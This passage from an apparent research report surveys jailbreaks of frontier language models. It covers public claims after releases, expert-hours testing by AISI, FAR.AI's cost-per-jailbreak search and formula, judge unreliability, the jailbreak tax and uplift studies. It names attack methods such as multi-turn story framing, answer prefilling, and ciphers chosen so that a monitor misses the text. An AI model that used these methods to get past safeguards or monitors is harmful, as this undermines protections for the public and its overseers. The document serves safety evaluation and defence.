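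The main argument against release is that Z.ai cannot recall or repair other people's copies of GLM-5.3. A model can also become more dangerous after release as people build better software around it. AISI improved only a leading model's instructions and tools, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Tests before release may therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with the weights.

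A commentary in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing their computer systems. AISI's view is partly compatible with this, as it notes that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so safeguards on today's best models can only delay misuse. But that delay is useful because it gives governments time to secure their systems.

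The argument is weaker for biology, where no software update can fix the vulnerability. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should judge the model by what it can do with its refusals removed, since some users will have that version within days.

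## How soon after release jailbreaks are found

People often claim to have jailbroken a hosted model within days of its release, which usually means that somebody got at least one forbidden answer. A universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, is harder to find, and testers measure the effort in hours of expert work instead of days since release. The same model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. For example, the public may get instructions for a petrol bomb within hours of release, while a specialist needs most of a working day to get reliable help with biological weapons.

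### Public claims

Much of the evidence on public jailbreak claims comes from the security press. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* covers a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* covers three claims about GPT-5. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) is about gpt-oss, two open-weight models OpenAI released in the same week as GPT-5. Business Today's *Gemini 3 gets jailbroken in minutes, teaches how to make smallpox virus* (2025) is about Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* is about Claude Opus 4.6.

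| Model and release | Who made the claim | Time after release | What they reported | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | NeuralTrust, which sells AI security | 2 days | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail (a petrol bomb), and some answers about drugs and toxins | None found |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous jailbreaker | About a day | Answers about methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware | OpenAI had described its safety tests at launch |
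| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, all security companies | Within a day | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail, and low scores on SPLX's own tests | OpenAI said it was continually improving its safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | AIM Intelligence, which sells AI security | By 5 December | Instructions concerning smallpox virus, sarin and explosives | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 6 February 2026 | AIM Intelligence | 5 days | Instructions concerning sarin and smallpox virus | None found |
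| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Pliny the Liberator | Shortly after launch | Screenshots and a supposed system prompt | Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safeguards |

All of these claims came from the people who made the jailbreaks, not from independent testers. The CIO Influence article is a press release from AIM Intelligence, and Dataconomy's is based on Pliny's posts on the social network X. The security companies have a commercial interest in reporting jailbreaks, because customers are more likely to buy extra protection if they believe a model's own safeguards are weak. NeuralTrust announces at the top of its website that it has raised $20 million. Its results may still be right, and its researchers later published a detailed paper on the Echo Chamber attack. But a company that sells protection gains little by announcing which models it failed to break. Developers, on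 the other hand, have an incentive to describe any jailbreak as minor.

Pliny has repeatedly announced jailbreaks soon after a launch, but the claims differ in importance. Jailbreaking gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already do by fine-tuning it. OpenAI had assumed that someone would fine-tune it and, before release, fine-tuned the larger of the two models for biology and hacking to find out how dangerous an altered version might become. A real jailbreak of Fable 5 would have mattered much more, but its developer rejected Pliny's claim to have found one.

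The table has no entry for Grok 4.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. This is not evidence that they took longer to jailbreak, because a jailbreak claim can easily go unnoticed, and anyone who finds a jailbreak worth selling or using has a reason to keep it secret.

A model's release date can be unclear. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted OpenAI's plan to give the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Developers also keep changing models after launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released that September. A jailbreak announced in November may therefore never have worked on the September version.

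The 30 minutes reported for the Opus 4.6 jailbreak are more likely to be the time AIM Intelligence's team spent on the attack than the time since the model's release. According to the press release, the company bypassed the model "in just 30 minutes following its release", but Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026) reports that the company announced its result five days after the release.

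### What a first-day claim can show

NeuralTrust got GPT-5 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail after three messages by building up a story. Tenable did it in four by posing as a student interested in the weapon's history. The model should have refused both times, but a Molotov cocktail is so simple and well known that the answers gave an attacker almost no help. Neither test showed whether the same approach would get help with a pathogen.

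By NeuralTrust's own figures, its attack on Grok 4 succeeded 67% of the time for Molotov cocktails, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for toxic substances or chemical weapons. This suggests that a jailbreak that works on one subject might work less often on another, though three subjects are too few to establish a pattern. Even so, a headline about Molotov cocktails would give a poor idea of how often the attack worked for toxic substances or chemical weapons.

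Results also depend on how the tested model is set up. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and gave it 13.6% for safety when its system prompt contained no safety instructions. With basic instructions, the score rose to 57.1%. Both scores are poor, but a careful company would not offer its customers the set-up that produced the first.

AIM Intelligence's claims are more serious because they involve weapons that can kill many people. Judging them requires knowing whether the instructions were correct and complete, how many attempts they took, and whether the method worked on other questions. Models can write convincing instructions that would fail in a laboratory, and only an expert is likely to notice. An answer about smallpox would be better evidence of a serious failure than an answer about sarin, a chemical weapon, because Anthropic's strictest protections covered only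 biological weapons when it introduced them in May 2025.

Some demonstrations aim mainly to attract attention. Android Authority reports that AIM Intelligence had Gemini 3 prepare a satirical slide presentation about the model's own security failure, called "Excused Stupid Gemini 3". The team also used the model's coding tools to build a website with instructions for sarin and homemade explosives. The bypass therefore worked for more than one kind of output, but these examples don't show that the instructions would work.

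### Crowds and old attacks

A model can be jailbroken quickly because its safeguards are weak or because many people are trying. Suppose one attacker would need 100 hours on average to get past a safeguard, with the same chance of success in every hour. With ten such attackers working independently, the first success would come after ten hours on average, and with 1,000 it would come after six minutes. Real attackers are not independent, so extra people help less than this, but a famous model can still be jailbroken sooner than an obscure one with worse safeguards. Any forbidden answer is enough for a post on X, so the jailbreaks made public reflect the subject where the model's safeguards are weakest.

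Attackers also prepare before a release. NeuralTrust published Echo Chamber on 23 June 2025, 16 days before Grok 4 came out. Echo Chamber did not jailbreak Grok 4 by itself, so the company added Crescendo, which Microsoft had described in April 2024, and succeeded after two more messages. The two days therefore mostly reflect the time it took to try known methods on a new model.

Sometimes an old jailbreak works unchanged on a new model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* describes one, shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, that also worked on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Such a model is vulnerable from release, and the date of the first public claim depends only on when someone tries the old jailbreak.

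A developer can check for this before launch by running old attacks on the new model. OpenAI did so for its GPT-6 models, using prompts that AI attackers had written to beat its earlier ones. These are the shares of attacks that each model refused, with all other safeguards switched off:

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
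| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores are partly a result of this design. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply memorised them. The cheaper models did worse. Old biology attacks still got past Luna's refusals about a quarter of the time, even though OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much. The smaller models in a family are therefore easier to jailbreak quickly, although the classifiers around them would stop some of these attacks in practice.

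### A safety tool that became a jailbreak

In 2025, a single researcher quickly turned a known idea into a jailbreak that worked on models from different companies. The researcher, who was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, was building a monitor to catch AI agents that secretly misbehave. To get training examples for the monitor, the researcher wrote a prompt that made models invent realistic records of agents behaving very badly.

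On 9 September the researcher began to wonder whether someone could misuse this prompt. After two or three hours of changes, the researcher had a template that reliably got harmful answers from one model. About three days later, the researcher had confirmed that it worked on three of four frontier models, without adjusting it for any of them. These times exclude the work on the original prompt, which already had most of the features that made the jailbreak effective.

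The template was a new combination of techniques that other researchers had already published. Pliny independently used similar techniques to jailbreak GPT-5.2, so others could well find the same combination. The MATS researcher began informing developers that September and has not released the prompt.

In a later, much larger test, the researcher tried the prompt on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and hacking. An answer counted as a success only if an automated judge gave it the highest score for harmful detail. The prompt succeeded on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and on none to Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. It worked almost every time on the DeepSeek models. Grok 4 had been among the easiest to break in autumn 2025, but Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer, about hacking. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the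 29 hacking requests, and 19 when it reasoned before replying.

Reasoning made some models much harder to jailbreak. The success rate fell from 99.4% to 23.5% on Kimi K2.5 when the model reasoned first, and from about 20% to zero on the newer Kimi K3. In most of its reasoning traces, K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, reasoning seemed to make the harmful answers more detailed.

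These results cover one prompt, run once per model and scored by one judge. The researcher had warned developers about the prompt, so a score of zero may mean that a company has fixed this particular weakness. xAI may have done so for Grok but has not confirmed it. The results still show that a few days of work by one person can remain useful against some companies' models many months later, while other companies' models resist it completely.

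### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with developers to find universal jailbreaks, often before a model is released. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies, describes two years of this testing with most of the leading developers. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

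AISI tested two unnamed leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and just over seven hours to jailbreak the later one, about 40 times as long.

That ratio compares two kinds of work. On the first model, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its inventor needed. On the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, and the seven hours include that work. The comparison is still good evidence of progress, because a model that can only be broken with a new attack keeps out people who can only copy existing ones. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours. But the comparison covers only two models and one team of testers, and AISI cautions that getting a model to comply does not establish that the answer is accurate or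 that a novice could use it.

Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric" and reports large differences even among recent models:

| What differed | Slowest | Fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart, both on biology) | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Subject (the same model) | About 5 hours for biology | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| Developer (recent models) | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

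Reports about the same model often conflict because its safeguards are stronger on some subjects than on others. A developer that has worked hard to block help with biological weapons may accurately report strong results on that subject, while people on X accurately report on launch day that they got the model to write something toxic. Davies gives this as one reason outsiders find it so hard to follow the state of jailbreaking.

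Davies and AISI both attribute the improvement mainly to companies' effort, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to smarter models. Among models in a public contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Subjects with few honest users, such as dangerous pathogens, are also easier to protect. AISI found that protection could be uneven even within a subject, and that models answered some undisguised malicious requests.

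The hours needed to find a jailbreak can also understate progress on safeguards, because the testers improve too. Davies notes that the team responded with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders got better. If a model released next year also takes seven hours, its safeguards may be considerably stronger than those of the model that took seven hours in 2025. For the same reason, Davies thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

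### OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked, because the version it was given to test had a configuration problem.

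The six hours it took to break GPT-5.5 on hacking are not directly comparable to the seven hours it took to break a different model on biology. The six-hour figure may even be a sign of improvement, because hacking is much harder to protect. In Davies's earlier example, the model that took five hours to break on biology took about 10 minutes on everything else.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 repeatedly before its launch on 9 July, and OpenAI improved the system after each round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some allowed the model to work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

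AISI's testers had access that ordinary attackers lack. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the reasoning of the model that checks conversations, and saw immediately how each classifier had labelled a message. This feedback lets a tester see whether a change has brought the prompt closer to success, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. The access also helps the developer by exposing weaknesses that might otherwise take months to find.

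OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. It tested the best result on CyberGym, a set of security tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That last result applies only to an attack OpenAI had already studied, and AISI's testers were finding others within hours.

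On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the company's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk conversations about biology but only 80.6% of those about hacking. This difference may help to explain why AISI's successes were in cybersecurity.

The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, were better. Four private red-teaming organisations searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Four such organisations had also tested GPT-5.6, for more than a month, and reported problems that OpenAI had to fix. OpenAI tried known cyber jailbreaks on Astra too, and none produced a qualifying exploit. However, it found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and then added protections against them.

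It is too early to conclude that Astra takes much longer to break than GPT-5.6. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden help and preserved the model's skill, so the testers may have found lesser ones that didn't count. OpenAI says it told the testers which safeguards had blocked a request, but does not mention giving them access to the monitor's reasoning, which the GPT-5.6 testers had. Its account of Astra's jailbreak testing also includes no test by AISI and no figure for hours of expert work. OpenAI does report about 200,000 processor-hours for one part of its automated search, but that figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models.

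GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the safeguards OpenAI built for GPT-5.6. AISI expected further testing to break those safeguards, but the new models' stronger refusals give an attacker one more obstacle.

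## What a jailbreak costs to find and what it gives the attacker

The hours experts need to jailbreak different models are hard to compare, because experts differ in skill and choose their own methods. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI instead ran one fixed set of attacks on several companies' models and calculated what an attacker would pay to find a working attack. The price varied more than a hundredfold. A low price matters only if the jailbroken model then gives useful help, which is harder to test.

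### How FAR.AI searched

FAR.AI's catalogue has 67 building blocks. Of the 67, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for instance inside an unfinished document that the model has to complete. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the request's form by encoding it or turning it into an image, and the last six are fixed follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so the researchers tested a sample. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

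The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whoever asked them, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical but stated a harmful aim openly. Trying every combination on every request to four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers dropped weak combinations early. They did this separately for each model and subject:

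| Stage | Requests in the subject | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%), which makes it a universal jailbreak |

An AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored every answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a list of expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three.

### What the search found

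| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-made combinations | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Each jailbreak in the table was universal in at least one subject. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's, which were not tailored to any particular model. Random and expert-made attacks did well on the same models and subjects, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

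Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent each of the 180 technical requests ten times in plain words, it gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Fable 5 did so for none.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The reason may be filters that block requests before the model replies. Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the plain biology requests this way, but less than 3% of those on any other subject. Grok's blocked more than 80% of the biology requests, and Fable 5's blocked every request on all five subjects. Other protections may also work. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked few of the plain requests about chemical weapons or explosives before the model replied, and the search found no universal jailbreak for those subjects either.

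### How the price is calculated

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search succeeded with 63 of 1,000 combinations, so an attacker would try about 16 combinations for each success, at roughly $3.65 per combination before any of the corrections below. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives about 56 combinations at $5 each.

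A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also worked out the expected cost for someone who gives each combination a quick screening and tests only the survivors thoroughly. In simplified notation, their formula is:

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *T* × *D*

Here *c* is the average price of sending one prompt. Every combination is first screened with eight prompts, and *s* is the average chance that it passes and goes on to the full 103. The researchers chose 103 because it is enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. *T* is the number of combinations the attacker should expect to try before one passes both tests. *D* corrects for near-duplicates. It rises above 1 when the working jailbreaks are small variations on one idea, because ten of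 these are harder to find than ten different ones.

In a hypothetical example, a prompt costs five cents, one combination in ten passes the screening, one in 50 passes both tests, and there are no duplicates. If each combination takes 17.5 prompts on average, the attacker pays an average of 0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44, to find one that passes both tests. Without the screening, the attacker would pay about $258.

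These are the results of the formula for the two weaker models:

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The ranking of the models by price is more reliable than the prices themselves. Depending on the screening rules, the typical price ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini, but Grok was always cheaper. The ranking of the subjects is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity and calls that the model's weakest subject, apparently based on the simple average. Under the formula, cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four subjects in which any jailbreak worked. The announcement also says that $58 was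 enough to get harmful information in every subject, which conflicts with the biology result.

### The $14,000 lower bound

If no combination works, *T* and the price are both infinite, so the researchers used a statistical lower bound for the price instead. Suppose that a share *p* of all possible combinations would work. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* is more than about 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three combinations in 1,000 work, and that an attacker should expect to try more than 330. The lower bound is the price of that many tries.

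This bound mostly reflects the size of the test. It is $14,200 for every model and subject where the search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 on biology, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger search that also failed would have produced a higher figure. The bound applies only to random search among these building blocks, and someone using another method might spend less.

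### What the prices leave out

The calculation assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including the building blocks, test requests and automated judge. It covers the price of prompts but not the attacker's time or the accounts they might lose by sending thousands of openly dangerous requests. But an attacker who copies a working jailbreak from someone else pays almost nothing.

More importantly, the test left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to improve the next attempt. Running them at this scale would have cost too much, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. AISI's experts, who adapted their attacks and had unusual access, repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. FAR.AI's result of zero for GPT-5.6 shows only that the model resisted a broad set of common, fixed attacks.

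The automated judge also made mistakes. The researchers labelled 600 answers by hand and found that it had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the 75% test. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%. The misses can't have been spread that evenly across jailbreaks, because ten expert-made biology jailbreaks did pass on the older Grok 4.3. But the fact that none passed on the four newer models is weaker evidence than it looks.

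FAR.AI sent the full details to the companies before publishing, so some of these jailbreaks may no longer work, but new models can have equally serious weaknesses. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the researchers started its answer with the same short text each time. This exploits the tendency to continue an agreeable opening, which Wei and colleagues described in 2023.

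### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the results together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a proposed minimum for all frontier models. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the catalogued attacks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. The standard requires only defences that other developers have described publicly and already use, such as separate filters on requests and answers. A developer whose model fails has therefore not adopted methods its competitors already use. A pass is much less informative, for the reasons above. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

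### Why success rates are hard to compare

An attack success rate depends on the requests, the model's settings, the number of tries and the definition of success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways. The simplest method counted any reply that contained no standard phrase of refusal. Another used a classifier trained on human preferences. The third used an AI judge that considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. These are the average success rates for four of the attacks:

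| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| A story within a story | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| No attack | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two of the three scoring methods and last under the third. The researchers read one model's 50 final replies to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal, but they give the attacker nothing useful. For the story attack, the AI judge counted many successes and the classifier counted none, so the judge was not simply the strictest of the three methods.

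The number of tries allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the story attack by 64% to 32%, but it had up to 25 tries per request and the story attack had one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave each attack five tries, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. They also reduced the rewriting attack's number of separate starting points, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

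Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a model that refuses all 100 times has an 87% chance of appearing to fail at least once. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B a set of plain requests, 100 times each. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, but the AI judge found a harmful answer for only half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand found one for 42%. They did not repeat their experiments or check the AI judge systematically against human labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

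The same problem explains why GPT-5.6 Sol can appear very weak in one test and very strong in another. The RedDarwin agents succeeded on every request, while FAR.AI found no jailbreak that met its standard. Both results can be right because the agents could switch attacks between tries, whereas FAR.AI required one unchanging method to work on most requests about a subject, which is much harder for the attacker.

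Public trackers use other measures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model's safeguards fail on a single attempt. In November 2026 it gave 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The first figure doesn't show how many universal jailbreaks FAR.AI's search would find on Gemini 4 Neon, or how much safer that model is than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones into one score. That is useful to a company choosing a product, but a model that is hard to jailbreak can still score lower because it refuses too many harmless requests.

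### How good jailbroken answers are

An attack can pass all of FAR.AI's checks and still produce a wrong answer, because the judge did not test accuracy. Researchers call the ability that a model loses when someone jailbreaks it the "jailbreak tax":

tax = 1 − (accuracy when jailbroken ÷ normal accuracy)

A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% when jailbroken, pays a tax of 25%.

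Nikolić, Sun and colleagues defined this measure in *The jailbreak tax* (2025). As Zhu and colleagues summarise it, they ran eight attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters, and compared the jailbroken models' accuracy in mathematics and biology with that of the same models without the training to refuse. The tax was close to zero for fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaking, but more than 90% for some attacks in which another AI model rewrites the request, as PAIR and TAP do. Rewriting probably lowers accuracy because it can change the question.

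Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on newer models. They applied their 28 jailbreaks, most of which experienced red-teamers had developed against real safeguards, to five Claude models. Each model took five multiple-choice science examinations, which were harmless and so had answers that the researchers could mark. For every jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of phrasing the task and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would. These are the average scores on two of the examinations:

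| Model | Hard science questions, normal | Jailbroken | Biology knowledge, normal | Jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

Across all five examinations, jailbreaking reduced performance by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at that setting still scored higher on every examination than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore do better with a jailbroken top model than with a weaker model that answers freely. Scores usually fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. For example, Opus 4.6's score on planning gene-cloning experiments fell from 97.0% to 73.2%.

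Boundary point jailbreaking, the automated attack developed at AISI, produced the most worrying result. It got past Anthropic's biology classifier on 92% to 100% of harmful prompts, depending on the model. On Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, it reduced the model's accuracy by only about 2%. The loss of accuracy matters less for most of the other jailbreaks, since the classifier blocked them anyway.

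The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 study had already found attacks that barely reduced the quality of a model's answers. The 2026 study did not test PAIR or TAP, so it doesn't show that those attacks no longer reduce it. It covers only Anthropic's models, and its researchers work for Anthropic, although the finding is not favorable to the company. The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse.

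Jailbreaks may reduce a model's ability more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent running a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by an average of 40%. When an attack used a cipher, the team wanted the agent to keep working in it, since a monitor would notice plain text, but the agent often switched back to plain text. The loss might be smaller with a better method, or larger if the attacker forced the agent to use the cipher throughout. Jailbreaks do not always cause a large loss on long tasks, though, as OpenAI's automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 showed in hacking.

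### From an answer to practical uplift

Uplift is the ability a person gains from a model beyond what they could get from other tools, such as a search engine. It depends on the person's skill as well as the quality of the model's answers. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the model's instructions for each are right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 will be right 36% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, that chance falls to 12%. An expert would notice many of the errors and ask again, but a novice might not discover them until the experiment failed. Even with perfect instructions, a person would still need equipment, materials and practice.

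Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 novices to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory, and randomly chose which of them could use AI models and which had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, though this difference could also have been due to chance.

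The trial is good evidence that a model's score on biology questions does not translate directly into success in the lab, but weaker evidence that AI gives novices no help. So few people finished the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and models have improved greatly since mid-2025. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might mainly need help with a specific problem.

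The share of requests a jailbreak unlocks is not enough to judge how serious it is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating scheme that also counts how much ability the attacker gains. That gain is easier to measure in hacking than in biology, because a tester can run a program in minutes to find out whether it works. An attacker can do the same without a laboratory and can have the model fix the errors.

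## How developers patch and strengthen safeguards, and how attackers adapt

The effort a jailbreak takes can change within weeks of its discovery. Developers block the weaknesses they learn about and build new classifiers, and attackers revise their methods in response. People often use "erode" for three different problems with safeguards. A safeguard can age, because it stays the same while people invent better attacks. Attackers can evade a patch by finding a variant that it doesn't cover. And a developer can cause a regression by releasing a model that lacks a protection its predecessor had.

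It is hard to observe how safeguards on hosted models become less effective against new attacks, because developers keep changing or retiring the models. The best evidence comes from trying new attacks on unchanged defences. For example, the RedDarwin agents more than doubled the average success rate of published jailbreaks on the same four models.

Evidence that jailbreaks can get around patches is easier to find. The research framing used by He and Li still worked on most requests after an AI assistant wrote five new versions of it. AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had already blocked.

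Franco found that persuasion worked far more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. This is the clearest sign of a regression, although he used a different attacking model for the newer one. Other comparisons of successive models are more reassuring. Timm and colleagues' search found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology. OpenAI's GPT-6 models refused far more of the old biology attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Regressions therefore seem limited to particular subjects or kinds of attack.

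### Shared prompts in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how long people kept circulating jailbreak prompts in ChatGPT's first year. They collected 1,405 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 accounts that shared these prompts posted only one, but 28 kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days.

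The researchers grouped the prompts by wording into 131 families. Families with fewer than nine prompts circulated for an average of 42 days, while the 11 larger families lasted an average of 208 days. The family around the original DAN prompt lasted from January to October 2023, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI's patches may have ended it. One of the five most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days.

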